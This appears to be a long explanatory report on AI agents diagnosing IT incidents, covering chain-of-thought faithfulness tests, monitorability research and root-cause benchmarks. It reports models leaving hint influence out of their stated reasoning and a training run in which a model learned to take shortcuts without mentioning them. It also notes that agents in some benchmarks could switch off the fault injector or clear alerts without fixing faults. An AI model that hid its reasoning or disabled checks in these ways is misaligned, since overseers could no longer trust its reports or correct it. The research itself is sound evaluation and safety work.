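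These are opinions about a demonstration that ran on exported data. Dix and colleagues did not measure whether the dashboard helped anyone find a cause faster or more often. One field operator said that a person standing next to an engine may hear a strange noise that nobody in the control room can hear. The operators were also wary of a button for rejecting false alarms, because a colleague who always clicked "object" could teach the system to stop showing real alarms.

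### What researchers can read inside a language model

Dividing a score among the inputs helps little when the input is thousands of log lines and the output is a paragraph. Interpretability researchers instead study the numbers a language model computes to produce each word. A single number is rarely meaningful by itself, because a concept such as "disk" usually corresponds to a pattern across many numbers, and each number is part of many patterns.

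*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these patterns from input to output in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found that a pattern for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento. Like blocking retries in the shop, this gives strong evidence because the researchers changed one thing and observed the result.

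Researchers examined how a language model added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, a correct method taught in school but not the one it had used.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those prompts were short. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was also small and much less capable than current models. A diagnostic agent may read tens of thousands of words of telemetry over dozens of steps, and nobody can yet trace the reasoning in an investigation of that length from start to finish.

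A less resource-intensive technique is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to detect one particular thing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, used probes to predict whether a model's response would be unsafe. In operations, a probe might flag a diagnosis that is probably a guess. Training it would require many labelled examples of guesses, and it still couldn't explain why the model chose the database. The probe may also detect a pattern that merely accompanies guessing, and could then fail on an unfamiliar kind of incident.

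Most operators can't use either technique because both need access to the model's internals. These operators rent a model over the internet and get back only text.

### Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares a model's written reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, to a scratchpad. A model can only get so far in one step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. Because the model uses this text to solve the problem, the text can reveal more than an explanation written afterwards. But it doesn't necessarily include everything that affects the answer.

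To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. Then they ask again and add a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the stated reasoning cites the hint as a reason. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which it does. If hints change 200 answers and the reasoning cites the hint as a reason in 80 cases, the rate is 40%.

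*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites the 2025 results that made this test well known. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted a hint's influence in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models are now old. Young ran a version of the test on 12 newer and older open-weight models (models that anyone can download), using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models admitted this in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size had little to do with its rate.

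Models disclosed using the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was an answer key obtained without permission, 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, and 35.5% when it claimed that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation. A diagnostic agent routinely encounters hints like the last two, such as a senior engineer's guess in the incident chat or an earlier diagnosis in the ticket. If the pattern carries over from exam questions to incidents, an agent could adopt somebody's wrong guess and present it as a conclusion from the telemetry.

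The exact rates are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in 2025 and 74.8% in Young's test. Young thinks the score rose because the new hints were more explicit, the definition of an admission was broader, and the provider may have updated the model. The rates also depend on how the answers are judged. For the same answers, one automatic judge gave an overall rate of 69.7% and a different procedure gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two figures were 68.3% and 98.9%. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case the model loses points for not admitting to a hint it never used.

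The most worrying result for an operator may be that the hint appeared far more often in the models' reasoning than in their final answers, because an on-call engineer at 3 a.m. will probably read only the final answer. Using a simple keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, however, and a short answer to an exam question has little room for the working.

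*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers insert a sentence into a model's written reasoning. The sentence tells the model to leave out an obvious answer, such as Einstein, and gives either a mild excuse or an outrageous one (hatred of humans). The paper reports that written reasoning can affect the answer, but the model's later explanation may not mention it.

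A model's written reasoning can also influence its answer less than the text suggests. Lanham and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, cut reasoning texts short or inserted mistakes and checked whether the answer changed. The effect depended heavily on the task. If the answer stays the same despite a mistake in the reasoning, the written steps can't have produced it.

An operator can check any single claim the agent writes. If it writes that the disk reached 100% at 19:42, the operator can check the disk metric. But the operator can't see an influence that the agent left out, such as last week's ticket.

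### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Training can make such omissions more common. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that passes the tests but does nothing else.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, that used a penalty meant to reduce shortcuts. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, so a developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the real number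 of shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

In a similar run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant after Google had removed the reasoning from view, according to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The penalty therefore probably caused the lack of such mentions in the other run.

One small run can't establish how large the effect would be elsewhere, but the mechanism is simple. A model can avoid a penalty on its text by changing either what it does or what it writes, and changing the text is often easier. A company that tunes a diagnostic agent on engineers' ratings of its explanations could apply the same pressure by accident, because an honest explanation such as "I copied this from the last ticket" would probably get a poor rating.

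### Reasoning that never becomes text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by a large group of researchers, argued that reading a model's reasoning was a promising but imperfect way to catch misbehaviour, and that the opportunity might not last. The evidence since then has been mixed, and the more recent findings are mostly discouraging.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had trouble shaping their written reasoning on request. This is reassuring because a model that can't control that text will struggle to hide anything in it. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has strong control, and that nobody knew this when the model was released because the test did not exist yet.

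By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can increase this control, as can training on text written by other models. OpenAI also found that models do more without written reasoning when the base model (the model before such further training) predicts text better. It calls these measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they improve. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with text prediction. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its own tests.

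A model's design can also affect how easily its reasoning can be inspected. In September, press reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning it runs the same layers several times before writing the next word, so more of its reasoning can happen without text. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) reports alarm among safety researchers and a statement from OpenAI's chief scientist that the company is committed to keeping the reasoning interpretable. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) questions whether such loops have much to do with hidden reasoning.

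Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It helped in three models where other training had made the reasoning less useful to a monitor. This is encouraging for catching unsafe behaviour, but it may help less with a diagnosis, because reasoning can predict the model's answer very well and still leave out why the model gave it. For example, a page of reasoning about the database predicts the answer "database" well, even if the model got the idea from an old ticket.

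### Summaries, silent updates and answers that vary

An operator may not be able to read the model's reasoning at all. In *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on Google's user forum, a developer complained that Google had replaced Gemini's detailed reasoning with a much less useful summary and had not documented the change. The full text remained available only in encrypted form, as a "thought signature". According to Google Cloud's documentation, some newer Gemini models return an error if a request lacks these signatures. The operator's software therefore has to store and send back a record the operator can't read.

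The developer suspected that Google wanted to stop competitors from learning from its models. Whatever the motive, summarizing the reasoning adds another step at which information can be lost. If the full reasoning shows that the diagnosis came from an old ticket, the summary may leave that out, and the operator can't check it against the original.

Providers can also change a model without telling anyone. Young accessed DeepSeek-R1 through an outside service and could not rule out that it had changed since the 2025 test. Similarly, an operator who tested a diagnostic agent in March cannot rule out in June that the model behaves differently under the same name. An investigator trying to reproduce a bad diagnosis may no longer have access to the model that made it.

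Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities they have computed. Developers can make the model always take the most likely word, but small numerical differences remain. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the last digits, and on a busy server that order can depend on what else is running. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything after that word may change.

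If an agent blames the database in 70% of runs on a given incident and the payment service in the other 30%, two runs will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An engineer who reruns the investigation the next morning may get a different diagnosis and can't tell from the two answers which is right. Running the agent ten times would show that its diagnosis varies, but agreement among the runs is weaker evidence than it looks. On the Tuesday with the faulty checkout release, all ten could blame the database because they would start from the same misleading telemetry.

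### Can testing replace an explanation?

Operators have long relied on colleagues who can't fully explain their reasoning. At Boxberg, Dix and colleagues found that tracing an anomaly to its cause takes a lot of experience. An engineer who thinks "this feels like the database" can't list everything behind that feeling. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for decades before anybody knew how. By the same argument, operators can rely on a diagnostic component with a good enough record without an explanation of its reasoning.

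This is a good argument where a record can build up. Kahneman and Klein (2009), two psychologists with very different views of expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that people should trust it only if the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the expert has had a chance to learn through feedback. Much the same applies to a learned component. A filter that hides routine alerts in the shop, for example, makes hundreds of similar decisions a week, and engineers can check a sample the next morning without looking inside the filter. If they check 300 independent decisions and find no mistake, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a filter that was wrong 1% of the time would get through 300 decisions without a mistake only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

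The same method fails for rare faults. A fault that happens twice a year would take 150 years to supply 300 cases, and one that has never happened supplies none. An average over all incidents can hide this problem. Suppose 95% of incidents are familiar and an agent diagnoses 98% of them correctly, but it gets only 20% of the new ones right. Its overall accuracy is still 94% (0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.20). An operator who knows only that figure will trust the agent far too much when a new kind of fault occurs.

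Simulated faults can fill part of the gap, but a general-purpose model's good behaviour in a drill may not carry over to real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. They also describe performance as "jagged", because leading systems can do well on hard tasks and fail at some easier ones. It's usually safe to assume that a human engineer who can diagnose a difficult database fault will also spot a full disk, but it's riskier to assume this of a model.

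Frequent feedback doesn't help if it is wrong. If an agent mistakenly attributes an outage to a database fault, a restart brings a brief recovery, and the engineer closes the ticket with that diagnosis, the agent's record improves because its mistake is recorded as a correct diagnosis.

Human experts, like AI models, have no practice with new faults and give unreliable accounts of their own thinking. But engineers differ from one another, so a second engineer may catch what the first missed, whereas two teams using the same model may get the same wrong answer. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that making AI more capable must not make it harder for people to scrutinise. New faults are a practical reason to agree, because there is no test record to rely on instead.

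That scrutiny is possible without a complete account of what happened inside the model. On the Tuesday, the timing of the retries and the record of releases would have given an engineer good reason to doubt the database diagnosis. Such records are equally useful for checking a colleague's hunch or a model's answer, provided a person or an agent looks at them.

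## Benchmarks with known causes: how often the diagnosis is right

Testing can replace an explanation only if the cause of the incident is known, and an incident ticket may record the wrong cause. Researchers therefore build benchmarks, which are collections of incidents with known causes, and count how often a system identifies the right one.

### Where the known answer comes from

Researchers usually break something on purpose. To test an agent on the shop's outage, a researcher would set up a copy of the shop, send it artificial customers and fill the database disk with junk. The researcher then knows exactly what caused the outage and when it began, to the second.

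But injected faults are often too easy to find. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) found that in most cases in popular public benchmarks, the faulty component also had the most prominent symptom. A program that picks whatever looks worst would do well on those cases. It would have failed in the Huawei Cloud incident, when database alerts outranked the alert for the full disk that caused them. Other injected faults have no visible effect. OperationsPAI, the project that produced the study, built a new benchmark that includes a fault only if it measurably slows users' requests or makes more of them fail.

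Researchers can also label real incidents afterwards. The telemetry is then genuine, but the label is only as accurate as the engineers' review. If the engineers wrongly blamed the database on the Tuesday of the faulty checkout release, an agent that correctly blamed the release would be marked wrong.

### Files, snapshots and live systems

The easiest way to present an incident is as a set of exported data files. Every agent gets the same data and anyone can repeat the test, but an agent can't get data that nobody exported. A snapshot, the format Cloud-OpsBench uses, preserves more of the system, such as its configuration and the map of its services, and the agent searches it much as an engineer would. With either format, the agent can't block retries for a few minutes and watch whether the database recovers. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting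 to sorting through logs.

Their own benchmark has 90 problems on a live test system, where an agent can make changes and see the effects. The applications are mostly demonstration programs with artificial traffic rather than real customers, and results can differ between repeated runs. Agents using models from early 2026 named the right cause in 38.1% to 72.6% of runs.

Live systems also give an agent more ways to cheat. In two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the fault injector is a program the agent can find and switch off. Clark and colleagues also note that a script that keeps restarting programs "solves" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair tasks, because the alert clears even though the fault remains. They hide their own injector and check the state of the system instead of the alert.

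*Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test on 21 of these faults, in which an ordinary program collected the evidence and a model called Jev chose among prepared answers. Each fault was run five times, and GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, passed 80 of the 105 diagnoses (76.2%). Every fault passed either all five times or none, so the 105 diagnoses hold little more information than 21 would, and the margin of error is roughly 18 percentage points either way instead of 8. It also means that an operator would not have discovered any of the system's mistakes by running it again.

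### OpenRCA

Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) consists of 68 GB of logs, metrics and distributed traces from 335 failures, divided into three datasets called Market, Telecom and Bank. Each question covers a 30-minute window with one or two root causes. The agent has to identify one or more of the component, the reason (such as "container memory load") and the time the fault began (to within 60 seconds). If any item is wrong, the whole case is marked wrong. A single window has about 2 GB of telemetry, far more than a model can read at once, so the agent has to write programs to search it.

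Microsoft presents the failures as real cases from enterprise software. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) treats the faults in Market as injected and describes the system as modelled on a demonstration web shop.

When the benchmark was released in January 2025, the best agent solved 11.34% of cases. LLM Stats, a website that collects model scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. RCAFlow, a 2026 system that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows, scored slightly higher with an older model. The table gives results as shares of all 335 cases. For the rows from Gopal and Krishnan, the shares are calculated by adding up the solved cases across datasets.

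| System | Model | Cases solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA's own agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3% | Microsoft |
| OpenRCA's own agent | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.3% | Gopal and Krishnan |
| OpenRCA's own agent | GPT-5.2 | 22.1% | Gopal and Krishnan |
| Not stated | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% | LLM Stats |
| RCAFlow | DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | Gopal and Krishnan |
| RCAFlow with extra written procedures | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2% | Gopal and Krishnan |

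Without its knowledge base of troubleshooting rules, RCAFlow solves only 11.9%, about as many as the best agent of January 2025. The best result therefore depends on rules that RCAFlow's developers have not released. These models are not new, so current ones may do better, but *DataTrace* (November 2026) still reports that strong models solve well under half.

### Does the agent lack a method or knowledge?

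An agent might fail on OpenRCA because it searches badly or because it lacks information about what a particular fault looks like in the telemetry. Gopal and Krishnan designed two experiments to distinguish between these explanations. A program flagged the abnormal readings in each window, and every version of their agent used GPT-5.2 and received the same list of those readings.

In one experiment, the researchers removed a five-step procedure from the agent's instructions: list every anomaly, cluster them by component and time, analyse each cluster, select the cause and reflect on the choice. In the other, they gave the agent a document of rules about what each kind of fault looks like. A language model had written these rules from an analysis of failures in one copy of the Market system, and the researchers tested them on a second copy. Under one rule, for example, if a component's disk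 reads suddenly jump, the agent should blame the reads even if the processor looks abnormal too.

| Cases solved, out of 78 | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 11 | 22 |
| With the rules | 28 | 33 |

The rules helped a great deal. Most of the gain came from their content, since a comparison document that the same model wrote from only the names of the faults and metrics led to 15 solved cases. An engineer can read and correct such rules, unlike whatever the model learned in training. The share of faults that the agent named correctly rose from 25% to 57% for types with at least three examples in the first system, but stayed at 12.5% for rarer types with one or two.

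Surprisingly, the procedure made the agent's diagnoses worse. Its selection step favoured the anomaly that began first, which seems sensible because a cause comes before its effects. When the researchers removed only that criterion, the agent solved 19 cases instead of 11, and its typical error in estimating when the fault occurred fell from 700 seconds to 34.

The spacing of faults in the benchmark probably explains this. In the first copy of Market, where Gopal and Krishnan checked the spacing, faults are typically 26.6 minutes apart, less than the length of a window. A window therefore often opens while the previous fault is still affecting the system, and an agent that prefers the earliest anomaly picks one left over from that fault. The same criterion might do much better in a live system if faults are rarer there.

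All these numbers warrant some caution because, apart from one repeat, each comes from a single run. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the gain from the rules is still statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the gain from dropping the procedure is not (p = 0.07).

### The first anomaly and the error audit

Gopal and Krishnan observed that OpenRCA's own agent often fails to look at all the files and tends to settle on the first anomaly it detects, regardless of when that anomaly began. Clark and colleagues saw much the same on their live system, where agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault, so OpenRCA's crowded windows can't be the only cause of this behavior. Several of the agents on the live system found evidence of the real cause but ignored it because it was unrelated to the anomaly they were already pursuing. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran the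 full OpenRCA benchmark on five models, for a total of 1,675 runs, and found that the most common kinds of failure persisted in the stronger models.

Gopal and Krishnan audited 70 cases from the first copy of Market to learn whether the data had contained the evidence for the correct answer. They gave a second agent that answer and had it look for a chain of evidence leading to it. They counted the mistake as a reasoning gap if the agent found a chain, and the data as ambiguous if it didn't.

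| What the agent had to name | Correct | Reasoning gap | Ambiguous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Reason | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

In one case, the shipping service had read 2,410 MB from its disk, while the checkout service had read only 15.5 MB. The agent listed shipping as a possible cause and gave the correct start time, but then dismissed it as a side effect because its trouble began later, and blamed checkout. In its notes, the agent recorded the figure for checkout but described shipping's reads only as "very large".

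The audit probably makes the agent look worse than it was, because someone who knows the answer can build a convincing case for it from evidence that would also have fitted other causes. Two site reliability engineers checked 30 of the judgements and mostly agreed with them, but they also knew the answers. Still, the labelled component showed abnormal readings in 69 of the 70 cases, so a lack of any signal can't explain many of the failures.

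### ITBench-AA

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) uses snapshots of incidents on Kubernetes, software that many companies use to run their services across groups of machines. It has 59 tasks, 19 of them unpublished so that models can't have seen the answers in training. In one public task, customers can't reach a shop's website, and the agent has to name the network rule that is blocking traffic to it. The alerts show when the trouble began, the traces and logs narrow the problem to traffic reaching the site, and the configuration files contain the rule.

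If an agent misses any of the true causes, it scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of the causes it named that are correct. For example, if the only true cause is a network rule, an agent that names the rule and one service that was not at fault scores 0.5.

In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 46%. By late November, the best scores in Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* were 56.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 55.6% for Step 5 Preview and 52.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra was not in the top three, although it needed the fewest steps, at 12.9 per task. Jha et al.'s *ITBench*, which introduced the original benchmark, found that agents resolved only 11.4% of reliability scenarios, though resolving an incident is a different task from naming its cause.

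These percentages are hard to translate into a rate of correct diagnoses. A model could score 47% by giving the exact answer in 47% of attempts and failing in the rest, or by finding the cause in 94% of attempts and adding one false suspect each time. An engineer could work quite well with the second kind of result, but a program that restarts every suspect would do needless damage nearly every time.

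Longer investigations did not score better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 steps and scored 46%. Models that kept investigating often added symptoms to their list of causes, or the tool that had injected the fault. It is odd to penalise naming the tool, because it did cause the incident within the test.

### ARFBench

Diagnosing an incident starts with reading the charts. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tests this skill with 750 multiple-choice questions about 63 real incidents at Datadog, which sells monitoring software. The easiest questions are about whether a chart shows an anomaly. Harder ones are about when it began, how large it was or what kind it was, and the hardest require comparing two charts to tell which changed first. A model drafted the answers with access to the engineers' discussion of each incident, and the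 researchers then corrected them by hand.

Four of Datadog's researchers answered a quarter of the questions. Two of them were experts in monitoring.

| Correct answers | All questions | "Is there an anomaly?" |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 24.5% | 50.0% |
| Always the most common answer | 45.1% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 82.0% |
| Toto-1.0-QA-Experimental (Datadog's own model) | 63.9% | 84.7% |
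| Researchers who were not monitoring experts | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Monitoring experts | 72.7% | 89.3% |

On the easiest questions, GPT-5 did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. The correct answer was nearly always "yes" because engineers had mostly shared charts that looked wrong. A model that had learned to answer "yes" would flood the shop's staff with false alerts on a normal day, when that answer would nearly always be wrong.

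The gap between people and models is uncertain because the comparison includes only two experts. The models are also old. Datadog's model still led in July 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmark scores.

Models and people often failed on different questions. GPT-5 correctly answered 11 of the 23 questions that both experts had got wrong. Xie and colleagues calculate that an expert and a model together would reach 87.2% if a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever either had it, which is close to the 90% expected if their mistakes were unrelated (1 − 0.373 × 0.273). In practice, an engineer who disagrees with the model has no perfect judge to decide which of them is right.

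### How the scoring rule changes the result

Many tools return a ranked list of suspected causes, and researchers often count an answer as correct if the true cause is among the first three or five. Random guessing scores much higher under this rule than when the true cause must be ranked first. With 11 components, a random ranking puts the right one first 9% of the time and in the first five 45% of the time.

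Gopal and Krishnan measured this effect on the 70 cases from Market. They compared random choice with a simple program that ranks components by how far their readings are from normal, and with FCI, an algorithm for inferring causes from statistical patterns.

| Correct component in the | First place | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.5% | 34.5% | 54.6% |
| Largest deviation | 25.7% | 64.3% | 82.9% |
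| FCI | 18.6% | 52.9% | 67.1% |

The same simple program is right 26% or 83% of the time, depending on the scoring rule, and it beats the more sophisticated method under every rule. Its score also depended heavily on a hint, because the researchers told each program whether to look at machines, services or the containers in which programs run. Without that hint, the simple program's score for the first three places fell to 14.3%, about what guessing would achieve.

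The difficulty also depends on what the agent has to name. Market has 56 possible components and 15 possible reasons, so a random guess at the component is right once in 56 tries, and a guess at both is right once in 840. In Bank, a guess at both is right once in 112 tries, so the same score is less impressive there. Some OpenRCA questions are also far easier than others. Of the 78 cases in the second copy of Market, 33 require only one item and only six require all three.

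Partial credit makes an even bigger difference when there can be several causes. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models found exactly the right set of causes in 20.7% of cases but at least one correct service in 76.0%. Which figure is relevant depends on who uses the answer. A list that includes the right service can save an engineer time, but an agent that acts by itself needs the exact component and fault, because different faults need different repairs.

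Averages over several systems can mislead as well. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026), in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, ran 16 methods on 11 systems from three groups of benchmarks. In six of the eight comparisons where one method's average lead over another was smaller than the spread of that lead between systems, the order reversed on at least one system. On several systems a simple program beat every published method. They also found that a duplicated column heading could make a method return the components in the order of the input file without an error message. None of the 23 papers they examined had released the answers for each case, so readers could not notice such a failure. An operator choosing a tool would learn more from a small test on their own past incidents than from the tool's place in such a ranking.

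### Where benchmarks and real incidents part

Two faults can occur at once, but OpenRCA tests this only in a mild form because the agent is always told how many causes to look for. Clark and colleagues added brief, harmless disturbances to their live tests every five minutes. This lowered the share of problems that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, diagnosed correctly from 72.6% to 62.6%. In another set of problems, services with a very short time limit and up to 30 retries were under heavy load when a brief slowdown set off a storm of retries much like the shop's. No agent named both conditions that together kept the storm going.

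A correct answer may also be missing from the answer key. Suppose the key for the shop's outage is "database disk full". An agent that traces the outage back to the backup job gives a more useful diagnosis but fails under strict matching. In OpenRCA's crowded windows, an agent may also be marked wrong for describing a real neighbouring fault.

Benchmarks contain only the telemetry someone chose to collect. OpenRCA's Telecom dataset has no logs, and the shop's out-of-space database error was in the logs. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* points out that OpenRCA also lacks records of new releases and configuration changes. Traversal sells a competing kind of tool, but the objection is fair, because without those records nobody could be sure that the checkout release was at fault on the Tuesday. Even with access to the data, agents can miss the cause. When Clark and colleagues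 made a disk return occasional read errors, every agent blamed the application's error handling, and none proposed checking the disk.

These scores also don't measure what happens after a wrong answer. On OpenRCA and ITBench-AA, a wrong diagnosis scores zero, the same as no diagnosis, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. The live tests include repairs, but agents restored service in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their first diagnosis was wrong, sometimes by recognising a symptom and applying the usual fix. In the shop, that could mean clearing the disk and leaving the backup job to fill it again. A failed repair gets the same score whether the agent restarted a healthy checkout service or deleted a week of customer orders.

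## Audits of the investigation behind the answer

On most benchmarks, an agent that correctly blames a full disk gets the same score whether it checked the disk or guessed. Some researchers therefore also examine the log of the agent's queries, results and commands to judge whether the agent had collected enough evidence to justify its diagnosis.

### Deciding in advance what evidence a diagnosis needs

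In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote down which observations would confirm each diagnosis before they tested any agent. Their benchmark has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault in two demonstration systems, a web shop called OnlineBoutique with 11 services and a booking site called TrainTicket with 41. The researchers injected each fault into a live system, checked that it had taken effect, and stored what twelve diagnostic tools returned at the time. An agent receives a description of the failure and queries these stored results. The same query always returns the same data, so two agents collect different evidence only if they send different queries.

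In one case, OnlineBoutique's currency service stops responding. Kubernetes forwards requests only to running copies of a program that carry certain labels. Here it looks for copies with the labels "currencyservice" and "production", but the running copies lack the second label, so requests reach none of them. The researchers list four facts that an agent could establish:

- M1: the list of copies that receive requests is empty.
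- M2: Kubernetes looks for both labels.
- M3: the running copies lack the "production" label.
- M4: the application's configuration file shows the mismatch directly.

The agent has enough evidence if it establishes M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3. Wang and colleagues call this structure an evidence graph because it also records which facts should come before others. An investigation that meets the condition has reached evidence closure, meaning the agent has collected every observation needed to confirm the diagnosis. Extra queries do no harm, and an agent can usually establish a fact in several ways. Two auditors with experience running Kubernetes reviewed every graph, and their review led to changes in 9.4% of them.

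In a similar case, an agent found that the shipping service had no copies to forward requests to, and that Kubernetes was selecting copies by the label "shipping_service". The agent correctly reported a label mismatch. The odd spelling was a good clue, but the agent never checked the labels on the copies, which read "shippingservice". The list would also have been empty if no copies had been running, which is another fault the benchmark includes.

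In another case, an agent saw a service's response time rise from 2 milliseconds to about 4,000 and blamed a delay written into the code. The code did contain a three-second pause, but the agent had never opened it.

### Correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence

Wang and colleagues tested eleven models and counted a diagnosis as correct only if it named both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best scores were 78% on OnlineBoutique and 68% on TrainTicket. The table shows five of the models.

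| Model | OnlineBoutique: correct | OnlineBoutique: evidence complete | TrainTicket: correct | TrainTicket: evidence complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% | 53% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% | 68% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 64% | 62% | 15% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% | 25% | 39% |

GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of the OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of the TrainTicket cases. These made up about 49% (33.1/68) and 43% (29.4/68) of its correct diagnoses, respectively.

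To check whether the evidence graphs were too narrow, the researchers read 100 investigations in which three models had reached the right answer without closure. In 73 of them, the agent stopped at a suggestive log message or event and never checked the setting or resource behind it. In 22, it guessed from evidence that also fitted other faults. Only five had confirmed the cause in a valid way that the graph did not include.

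The standard is still strict. If the shop's database logs that it has no space left, most engineers would be fairly sure that the disk is full, but the agent would get no credit for closure until it checked the disk. Wang and colleagues defend this by arguing that somebody has to find the faulty part before repairing it. The log message might be enough to decide which team to call, but an engineer would want to know which disk is full before deleting anything.

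The researchers score the agent's tool use and ignore what it writes about its reasoning. A model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer, and a model that knows Kubernetes well could write a convincing account of a label mismatch without checking any labels. The test software itself records the queries and replies, so the model can't invent them.

But this record shows only what the agent retrieved, and the agent may not have used it. Qwen3-14B collected all the necessary evidence and still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of the OnlineBoutique cases.

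An agent can investigate more thoroughly without a change of model. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 both in the simple step-by-step design and inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents, with a limit of 50 queries for each. On TrainTicket, closure rose from 38% to 81% and accuracy from 55% to 67% with Codex. On OnlineBoutique, closure rose from 68% to 83%, but Codex used about 2.3 times as much text. Taking more steps doesn't by itself make an investigation more thorough. Qwen3-8B took almost 16 steps per case on OnlineBoutique, but 45% of its queries repeated earlier ones, and it reached closure in only 19% of cases.

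Most of the models in *Cloud-OpsBench* are well behind today's best. *DataTrace* tested seven newer ones, available by July 2026, on faults in database pipelines. In its main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because the exchange rates are a day old. The evidence path runs from the rates through the payments to the revenue table. If an agent blames the rates after inspecting less than half of this path, its answer is scored as correct but unsupported.

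The seven models answered correctly in 48% of cases on average, and an average of 18% of each model's correct answers lacked support. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 68.8% correct, but 14.8% of its correct answers were unsupported. The measure sometimes penalises a sound investigation, since in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent could take a legitimate route and still cover less than half of the accepted path.

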